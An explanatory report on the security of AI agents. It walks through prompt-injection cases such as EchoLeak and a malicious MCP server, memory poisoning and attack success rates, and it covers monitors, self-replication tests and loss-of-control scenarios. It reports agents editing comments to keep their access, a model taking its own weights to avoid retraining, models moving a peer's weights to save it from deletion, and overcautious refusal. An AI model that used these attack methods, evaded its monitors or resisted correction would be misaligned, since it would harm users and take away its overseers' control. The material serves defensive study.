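Defenders use agents too. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 attack and argues that the abilities that help attackers also make the model crucial for defence. According to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, Google has an agent called Big Sleep that looks for flaws in software and an experimental one called CodeMender that repairs them. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attack that the company believes criminals developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw. The criminals planned to use the attack widely, but Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding it beforehand.

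Defenders have some further advantages. AI companies can give them the strongest models early, as Anthropic does for selected partners. Google found that the automated attack systems now in use are faster but less stealthy, so a defender who is watching has a good chance of noticing them. Sophos still considers ordinary precautions effective, such as installing security updates promptly, if the defender also responds quickly.

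Attackers have an advantage even when defenders have equally capable agents. A defender has to test a repair and install it on every machine without disrupting anyone's work, while an attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw and doesn't care what breaks. An agent that can repair software in minutes is therefore little help if an organisation takes months to install the repair. In August 2026, attackers began a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages printers, four days after its flaws became public. According to TechRadar, they hit hundreds of organisations, probably with the help of AI. The UK schools that Bitdefender studied still had ten computers running Windows 10 nearly a year after Microsoft had stopped supporting it.

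Attackers can also use agents to get around particular defences. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that had agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. If one did, the agents rewrote the software until it went undetected. Attackers used to have to do this work themselves each time defenders learned to recognise their tools, and the agents left this group with very little of it.

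Faster defence would require agents that can install patches, cancel credentials and shut down servers without waiting for a person. Such an agent needs access to nearly everything it protects, so an attacker who took it over would gain the same access.

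## Agents hijacked through the data and tools they use

An attacker can sometimes take control of someone else's agent just by putting text where the agent will read it, which is called prompt injection. He doesn't need to have his own agent, steal a password or break into the computer that the victim's agent runs on. Researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives in an email, web page or document that the agent handles in its normal work. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls indirect injection agent hijacking.

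### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

The office assistant's model receives the manager's request and every email it has opened as one long text. Developers can label the emails as untrusted and train the model to give the manager's words more weight. But the labels are just more text, and no other part of the system enforces the model's learned tendency to favor the manager's words.

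*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains the problem by comparing it with an attack on databases. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it treats everything in its input as material for predicting the next token.

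Even a model that could always identify which words came from outside would face the harder problem of deciding which outside requests to follow, because the manager wants strangers' emails to influence the assistant. When she tells it to reply to this week's renewal requests, she is asking it to do what customers ask. The assistant should send a price list to a customer who asks for one, but refuse a customer who asks for everyone's contact details. Both requests may be polite, and the emails don't show what each sender is entitled to.

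### The confused deputy

Suppose an attacker sends the firm a renewal request containing a hidden instruction to send him the customer database. Nothing happens until the manager asks the assistant to deal with the renewals. The assistant then opens the email, and the harness adds its contents to the model's input. If the model treats the hidden instruction as part of the job, it requests the customer records and attaches them to its reply. The database and the mail service process its requests because the assistant's credentials are valid, even though the attacker never had a login for either.

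A hijacked agent is a kind of "confused deputy", a term security specialists used before language models existed for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whom it is acting for before it opens a file. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the risk but can't remove it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

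David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. By his reasoning, the manager should connect an agent that reads strangers' email to the mailbox, the drive and the database only if the firm could survive a stranger having access to all three.

### Web pages and email

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described indirect prompt injection when most people assumed that only the person typing the prompt could attack a model. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-completion programs and their own test applications. A hijacked chatbot without tools mostly misleads the person reading its answers, so the danger has grown as developers have given models tools.

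By 2026 people were planting such instructions on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches for them by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Some of the instructions it found were harmless, such as those to make an AI change its tone, but others were meant to make agents delete files or reveal passwords for online services. Forcepoint found a page with complete details for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money.

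Google recorded a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. The number of pages containing them could still be small, and the scan didn't measure how many agents followed them. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests shared tools. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing such tools to target agents.

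### A serious flaw in an office product

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee one email, even if she didn't click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question about her work, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents and follow the instructions in the email. Her software then passed the data to the attacker while displaying Copilot's answer.

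Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, so a manager reviewing its tools might have concluded that it couldn't send data out. The researchers also got past three defenses that Microsoft had installed: a filter to detect injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved web addresses.

They reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It affected a real product, but Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked this way.

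A similar flaw, called ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack also began with one email. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft in its own records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

A lack of known victims is therefore only mildly reassuring. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to look only at an agent's final answer, so a hijacked agent can do harm and still give an answer that shows no sign of it. The office assistant could send the attacker the database and truthfully report that it had replied to all four renewal requests.

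### Malicious servers and shared add-ons

An attacker who controls one of the agent's tools doesn't need to fool the model. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a service for sending email, publishes an MCP server on GitHub. Someone had copied the code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. The first 15 versions of the copy worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the copy's developer a hidden copy of every email that went through the server.

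The model could not detect the copying, because the tool sent the email as requested and reported success. A model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked just as much, and a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have found nothing wrong. Some of the copied emails may have contained password-reset links.

Koi estimated that the server was leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The estimate assumes that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement, and one organisation can download a package many times. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total and says the developer uploaded the package on 15 September. If that date is right, the package had been available for two weeks at most when the news broke, so Koi's description of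 a tool that teams had trusted for months doesn't fit this case well. The same attack would work at least as well with a tool that people had trusted for that long.

After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new downloads but left existing copies running, so users had to remove the server themselves and change any passwords that had passed through it.

Shared add-ons create a similar problem. Users of some agents exchange files of written instructions, often called skills, that explain how to do a particular job, such as preparing a tax return. The agent has to follow these instructions for the skill to be useful, and a user who installs a skill has told the agent to trust it. Teaching a model to ignore instructions in documents therefore can't protect users from a malicious skill they have installed. Someone has to check who wrote the file and what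 it contains before a user installs it.

### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. An injection usually loses its effect when the session ends, but one that gets into the agent's notes can last for months. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by Forcepoint. A travel assistant with browser access read a web page about emergency bookings that contained text hidden from human visitors. The assistant saved the text as a useful fact. When someone later asked it for travel advice, it recommended the attacker's fake booking company.

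An AI office assistant might similarly end up with a false note in its memory that a supplier has changed its bank account. Weeks later, the manager legitimately asks it to prepare that supplier's payment, and the assistant reads nothing new from the attacker that day. Anyone who investigates only that session will see that the assistant relied on its notes, as it should.

Forcepoint suggests giving each new memory a risk score and rejecting the riskiest or asking the user to confirm them. Asking for confirmation makes memory less useful because the user has to answer more questions, and a well-written false note may score no worse than a true one. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that different research teams published four attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026. One used poisoned memory, and another targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

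### How often attacks succeed

The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a spring 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every system was compromised at least once. In a later competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). They had to hijack the agent and also hide this from the user, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

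The best models have since become much harder to hijack, but others remain vulnerable, so an operator's choice of model matters a great deal. An attacker has a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Newer results from Gray Swan's public tracker put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% within 15 attempts, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

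A low success rate per attempt can still add up over many attempts, just as an agent's own violations do. The table compares published results with the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of attacks and p is the chance that each one succeeds. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. Opus 4.6 was controlling a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The last column shows what the formula predicts.

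| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't measure progress from one model to the next. But in each row the real figure is lower than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others stay hard to exploit however often the attacker tries. Repeated attempts still raised the attacker's chance of success against Opus 4.5 about thirteenfold.

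An attacker can also try each of many victims once. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, sending one email to each of 10,000 firms with the same assistant would hijack the assistant at about 20 of them. The attacker can practise elsewhere first, so a firm may face an attack that has already succeeded against another target. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others.

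If a firm's office assistant opens one skilled attack every working day, or 250 a year, and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one hijack that year. The real chance is probably lower, both for the reason suggested in the table and because few criminals are as skilled as the people who compete in these tests. With a weaker model, the chance would be far higher.

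### Why a score of zero can mislead

Opus 5 did even better than 2%, resisting every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.8, let through 31.5% of attacks in a test with 129 browser environments before safeguards engaged. Opus 5 was tested in Anthropic's own software, which may account for part of the difference. An operator who runs it in other software can't assume that it will resist every attack.

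An agent that stops every attack in a safety test may still be vulnerable to others. Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test it, and the firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each without a single success. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked in roughly 60–80% of a small number of trials. The firm's test shows that Auto Mode stops those 72 attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

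Different companies' figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with known attacks on one kind of system, whereas Anthropic's attacker adapted to what the model did, so OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 may not be as much better than 31.5% as it looks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked through the chat window but failed more often when attacked through tools and outside content. A good score for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that an agent built on the same model will resist attacks.

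### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to resist injections by showing it many examples. OpenAI built an attacking model for this purpose and also uses it to find weaknesses before release (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The attacking model learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. But Zorz reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

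Training can also make a model too cautious. An assistant that treats every instruction in an email as an attack might refuse to fill in an order form when a customer asks it to. Developers have to balance these refusals against successful attacks, and an assistant that did nothing would get a perfect score on a test that counts only successful attacks.

Filters check what goes into the model or what comes out, and can make attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker targeting its browser agent succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Filters seem to help less against an attacker who keeps trying. In the Opus 4.6 test, safeguards reduced the attacker's chance of success within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

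A filter also stops innocent messages. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 emails a month, of which ten are attacks, and its filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 emails, and only one in twelve will be an attack. Someone has to read all the flagged emails, or about 100 customers will wait for an answer. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

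### Designs that assume some attacks will succeed

The NCSC concludes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" but is slightly more hopeful, presenting its own safety rule as something developers need until researchers find a way to reliably detect and refuse attacks. The recent fall in attack success rates only partly supports that hope. A model that resists 99.8% of attacks is much safer, but unlike a parameterised query, it can't guarantee that the next attack will fail.

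David C therefore recommends ordinary software that limits what the agent can do, whatever the model has read. He cites a paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on such designs. In one version, a first model sees only the manager's request and plans the steps. A second model reads the emails but has no tools, and can return only particular facts, such as a customer's name and the product she wants. This way, an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the plan.

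But agents are useful largely because they can change their plans. If the first model hadn't allowed for discount contracts, for example, the office assistant would never have looked for the discount list. The design also can't verify whether the facts are true, so an attacker could still give a false name or bank account.

David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While handling a customer's email, the assistant could then open that customer's record and price list but nobody else's. The attacker's request for the whole database would fail even if the model tried to carry it out. The firm would have to verify who sent each email and divide its files by customer. The assistant could also no longer answer questions that require comparing two customers.

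### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. But the rule's last property covers making changes as well as sending messages, so it also applies when an attacker wants to delete the customer records rather than steal them.

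The office assistant has all three properties, and removing any of them would cause the firm problems. If the assistant reads email only from senders the firm trusts, new customers get no reply, and an attacker who takes over a trusted customer's account can still reach the assistant. If it loses access to the database and the private files, it can't find anyone's discount. If the manager has to approve every outgoing email, 60 replies a day at 30 seconds each will take her half an hour, and she may soon approve them without reading. Meta acknowledges this last danger, and also accepts that some of the most popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody watching, don't fit the rule well.

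An agent can switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it can search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. This works better for research than for answering email, because the office assistant has to read a customer's email, look up her record and then write back.

Any rule that counts an agent's properties within a session can miss attacks that pass through stored memory. If the assistant saves a note while reading a stranger's email and uses it the next day in a session with no outside input, the attacker's text has still reached that session. The firm would have to treat such notes as untrustworthy input. The rule also wouldn't have prevented the Postmark theft, because an agent that read nothing from strangers and sent only approved messages would still have leaked every one of them through the malicious server.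 Meta says its rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

Developers can also monitor their agents for signs of an attack. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. Logging works less well against someone who has practised on their own copy of the same product.

### Using the weakness against attackers

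Criminals' agents also read untrusted text, because everything on a victim's network comes from someone else. The security company Tracebit sells decoy passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder finds them. It added a short text to some of these, designed to trigger the safety training of any agent that read it, and tested them on an imitation of a company's cloud system. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports 152 runs with agents built on five models. The agents achieved at least one of their goals in 91% of runs without the text and in 15% of runs with it. Agents running on Opus 4.8 took full control of the cloud account in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it.

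Tracebit hasn't tested the text on models stripped of their safety training. The text works by triggering that training, so it might not affect an attacker using an open model altered in this way, although the decoy password would still raise the alarm.

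## From one unauthorised action to lasting loss of control

Summer Yue stopped her agent by running to her computer, Railway recovered PocketOS's data, and OpenAI contained the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. For an agent's first unauthorised action to lead to permanent loss of control, people would have to miss the action or fail to stop it. The agent would then have to keep its access, get money and computing power, copy itself or enlist other agents, and withstand attempts to remove it.

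Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent that reaches any of these five stages has a 10% chance of getting through it. One unauthorised action in 100,000 would then end in lasting loss of control, so if agents around the world took a million unauthorised actions a year, about ten would end that way. Nobody knows the real value of either number. Researchers also can't work out the overall chance by testing each stage separately and multiplying the results, because an agent skilled enough to hide is probably good at the later stages too.

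### Going unnoticed

An agent's integrations can help it escape notice. The office assistant can delete a warning the mail service sends to the manager, and if the firm connects it to the log storage system, it may be able to edit the logs as well. Often an agent doesn't need to hide to go unnoticed. OpenAI's security monitoring raised its first alert eleven days after agents set up the message board they used in the Hugging Face attack.

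Noticing isn't enough either. Bouke points out that a monitor that only watches has no effect on whether an agent oversteps. Take an agent that can't finish its task within its limits and can try as often as it likes. The chance that it eventually oversteps is

e / (e + g + d),

where, at each attempt, e is the chance of an unauthorised effect, g is the chance that the agent safely gives up, and d is the chance that a monitor stops it. If e and g are both 1% and nothing can interrupt the agent, it oversteps half the time. A monitor that stops it in 8% of attempts cuts this to 10%. The formula assumes that the three chances stay constant, which they won't if the agent learns from its failures.

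Operators often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. A monitor that accepts these reasons will let the attack continue.

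*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, suggests that an agent's early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, while a more capable agent may learn to pace its activity and make it look legitimate. If so, people will probably catch clumsy agents first, which would give them some warning, but a year without alerts would be less reassuring about a very capable agent than about a weak one.

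### Keeping access

An agent is hardest to shut out if its integrations let it create new ways in. If the manager gives the office assistant access to the accounting service through her own account, the assistant can create a second login that will still work after she changes her password.

Real agents have shown some of the persistence that a lasting loss of control would require. Eastern Eye's *When Anthropic and OpenAI crossed the line* reports that in AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 edited its earlier comments after someone challenged it, and considered abandoning its accounts for new identities. GitHub later disabled the fake accounts. This is evidence that a model will look for ways to keep its access, but not that it can succeed once the owner of a service is looking for it.

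A problem can also come back even if no agent keeps its access. When OpenAI rebuilt the service where its agents were leaving messages, it erased the messages, but within days an agent with an impossible task had set up a new message board. The behaviour returned because the same kind of model was still getting the same kind of task.

### Money and computing power

An agent needs computers and a way to pay for them if it is to keep running after its operator's account is closed. AISI's *RepliBench* uses 20 tests to measure whether agents can get these, and whether they have the other skills needed to copy themselves across the internet: obtaining their own model, installing it on new machines, and keeping those machines out of human control. The tests use simulated versions of outside services where possible.

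When AISI first ran the tests, the seven models it tested were good at using cloud companies' websites and making cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All seven failed a simple identity check of the kind banks run on new customers. On 15 of the 20 tests, the best model had a better-than-even chance of passing at least once in ten tries. This measure is generous, because a model with only a 7% chance of passing on each try has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries.

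Later models did much better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 tests and uses average success rates, a stricter measure. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computers, and worst at installing themselves and staying installed.

According to AISI, a model that fails these tests probably can't replicate, but passing them doesn't show that it can, because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results.

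An ordinary integration can remove the obstacle that stopped all seven models. A bank or cloud company checks a customer's identity when she opens an account, so an agent she later connects to that account doesn't have to pass the check. An AI office assistant with its firm's cloud login could rent a server on the firm's card, up to any spending limit the firm has set. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 had no such account and failed to buy even a phone number.

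### Copying itself

None of the office assistant's integrations would let it copy its own model. The model runs on its supplier's computers, and the harness only sends requests there. If the assistant installed a second harness on a rented server, that harness would send its requests to the same supplier, which could cut off both. To become independent of the supplier, an agent needs its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the agent would have to steal those of a closed one.

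Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process instead of its parts. The researchers, from Palisade Research, told agents to break into a second machine and install a working copy of a model there. They left out runs in which the model refused, so the table also gives the success rate across all runs:

| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
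|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 33% | 27% |

Only the two Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6 was very good at spreading this model, which was much worse than Opus at the same task. Refusals protect less against misuse than against spontaneous replication, because the researchers could often get past the Qwen models' refusals by rewording the request.

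In a separate demonstration, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B made a second copy, which made a third. The chain ran across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that this worries researchers because shutting down one machine isn't enough if working copies are running elsewhere.

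Such copies would multiply only if each one made, on average, more than one new copy before someone removed it. In the chain experiments with the larger Qwen model, about 6% of attempts succeeded at the third machine. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts, on average, to make another. Air and colleagues estimate that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 figure of ten days for the median time a company takes to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy that survived for ten days would make about 14 more. If copies survived for only 12 hours, each would make an average of 0.7, and they would eventually die out.

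This calculation is far too favourable to the agent because it assumes a supply of suitable machines. Each target in the experiment had one easy flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, and the researchers gave the agent its address. A real target would also need chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable, vulnerable machines would probably be the main bottleneck, but they didn't test this. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less alarming result on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

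The agents were also following instructions. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication when it published its trends report in 2025. They also describe an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. Researchers had to create unusual conditions to produce this behaviour.

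Outside experts said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that criminals using agents are the bigger concern. A criminal can supply the first server, the money and the instruction to spread, so the criminal's agent can skip several stages that an agent acting alone would have to complete.

Developers have loosened their safety policies on autonomous replication as test scores have risen. Air and colleagues note that autonomous replication no longer triggers the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in Anthropic's 2026 policy. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer holds back a release.

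### Enlisting other agents

An agent can get help without copying anything if it can send messages that other agents read. Email is enough, because the office assistant's replies may go to customers whose own assistants open them. A shared drive or a team chat would also work.

Agents have helped each other without an operator telling them to. The clearest real example is the message board in the Hugging Face attack. Eastern Eye reports that separate agents also began working together in AISI's tests. *Signals in the Noise* describes experiments in which researchers set up a scenario where a model faced deletion, and other models moved its weights to a different server to save it.

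Text can also spread through agents without any of them planning it. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Cohen and colleagues showed that a malicious prompt could copy itself from one AI application to another, like a computer worm. Such a prompt doesn't need model weights or powerful chips to spread. If one reached the office assistant in an email and made the assistant repeat it in every reply, switching off the assistant would not remove the copies already in customers' mailboxes.

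More agents, like more actions, also mean more chances for one of them to overstep. Bouke warns that agents that share their findings aren't independent, and treats the effect of sharing as an open question. Sharing could plausibly make overstepping more or less likely. On OpenAI's board, one agent's discovery of working credentials gave all the others a way in, but a shared solution could let agents finish permitted tasks sooner.

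In some of the simulations by Huang and colleagues, several AI systems coordinate to get around restrictions that none could easily overcome alone. An operator who tests one agent at a time would miss this kind of failure.

When an agent enlists other agents, more people have to act to stop them all. None of the agents becomes independent, because each still runs on some company's computers. But while OpenAI could stop its own agents by itself, agents belonging to 50 firms would stop only when all 50 operators, or the companies that supply their models, had agreed there was a problem.

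### When switching off is too costly

An agent can be hard to remove even if it doesn't resist, because people have come to depend on it. Suppose the firm's office assistant has answered every customer for two years, and the employees who used to do the job have left. If it starts making unauthorised refunds, the manager can still revoke its credentials, but then nobody will answer the customers. She may leave it running while she looks for the fault.

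Deciding whether to shut down an agent is much harder when it runs a critical service. If it balances a power grid or clears payments between banks, a sudden shutdown could do as much harm as the fault. Such an agent can also cause a disaster without acquiring money, copying itself or finding allies, because its normal work already connects it to systems that millions of people depend on.

There is some early evidence of this kind of access in finance. AISI classified over 1,000 public finance-related MCP servers by how much autonomy they give an agent. A growing share of the servers released between December 2024 and July 2025 let agents carry out transactions, rather than only read and analyse data. The count relies on publishers' claims about their own servers, and it doesn't show that any bank uses them.

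This kind of dependence could lead to passive loss of control. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes two relevant studies. In one, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower a few months after they started using it. In the other, 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both effects concern individuals and fall far short of a society losing the ability to run its own services. But they suggest that the longer people leave a task to AI, the less able they are to take it over.

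### The International AI Safety Report's position

The Safety Report, published in February 2026, distinguishes active loss of control from this gradual kind. Bengio and colleagues write that active loss of control requires AI systems that can undermine human control, have a tendency to use that capability, and operate in an environment that gives them the opportunity. They describe the environment much as Stix and colleagues do, by criticality, access and permissions.

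Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems didn't pose an immediate risk of loss of control. Models had shown some of the relevant skills in laboratories, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they couldn't work on their own for long enough. Bengio and colleagues also report that experts disagree widely about the risk. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts disagree because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

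The conclusion about working alone became outdated fastest. Within six months, agents had pursued an attack on a real company for several days, and Mythos 5 had spent 34 hours on one software project. The conclusion about persistence remains more accurate. Palisade's experiment came after the report, but it used machines that researchers had prepared. Nobody has documented an agent that kept running on outside computers after its operator tried to shut it down. According to Bouke, a United Nations scientific panel called the largest of the summer's incidents an early warning of loss of human control and asked for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

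### The argument that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against expecting a lasting loss of control. They expect AI to spread slowly through society, several layers of defence to catch most failures, and people to recover from the rest. Both contributed to the Safety Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer.

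If they are right that adoption will be slow, operators will have years of smaller failures to learn from before they connect agents to power grids. The evidence on pace is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, but asking a chatbot a question is different from letting an agent move money. Slow adoption also gives no protection against agents that haven't reached customers yet. Most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, for example, ran on an unreleased model.

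Layers of defence work best when they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through one attempt in 1,000 if they are independent, but one in ten if the same attempts defeat all three. AI monitors are less independent, because an argument that misleads the agent may also mislead a monitor that reads it, as happened in the PyPI incident. A person with no connection to the AI company is much more independent. For example, the attack on the open-source project failed because its maintainer refused the code.

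Bouke found that the agent's surroundings let an unauthorised action succeed in 20 of 22 incidents. People mostly write incident reports when a defence has failed, so this figure doesn't show how often layered defences hold.

The sceptics' best evidence is that every known incident ended without lasting loss of control, but some ended only because the test ended. Nobody stepped in to stop Anthropic's January 2026 break-in, for example, which the company discovered months later when it searched old transcripts. That run is good evidence for limiting how long an agent can work, but not for people's ability to spot trouble. The agents in the summer's incidents also depended throughout on computers that their developers or testers could switch off. Nobody has yet had to remove an agent that didn't depend on such computers, so we can't tell from these incidents whether people could do it.

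For recovery to help in the long run, developers must also learn from each failure. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when the company reconstructed its misconfigured test. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what a customer's agent could complete.

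Even an agent that spread by itself might not cause a catastrophe. AISI thinks the consequences could range from a nuisance, like an especially bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and security teams already deal with self-spreading malware. But Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian, as quoted by Futurism, that a rogue AI would soon be impossible to switch off because it could spread copies of itself across thousands of machines. For that to happen, copies would have to multiply faster than defenders remove them, which, according to Palisade's own figures, depends heavily on whether a company takes ten days or half a day to find an intruder.

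## Limiting what agents can reach

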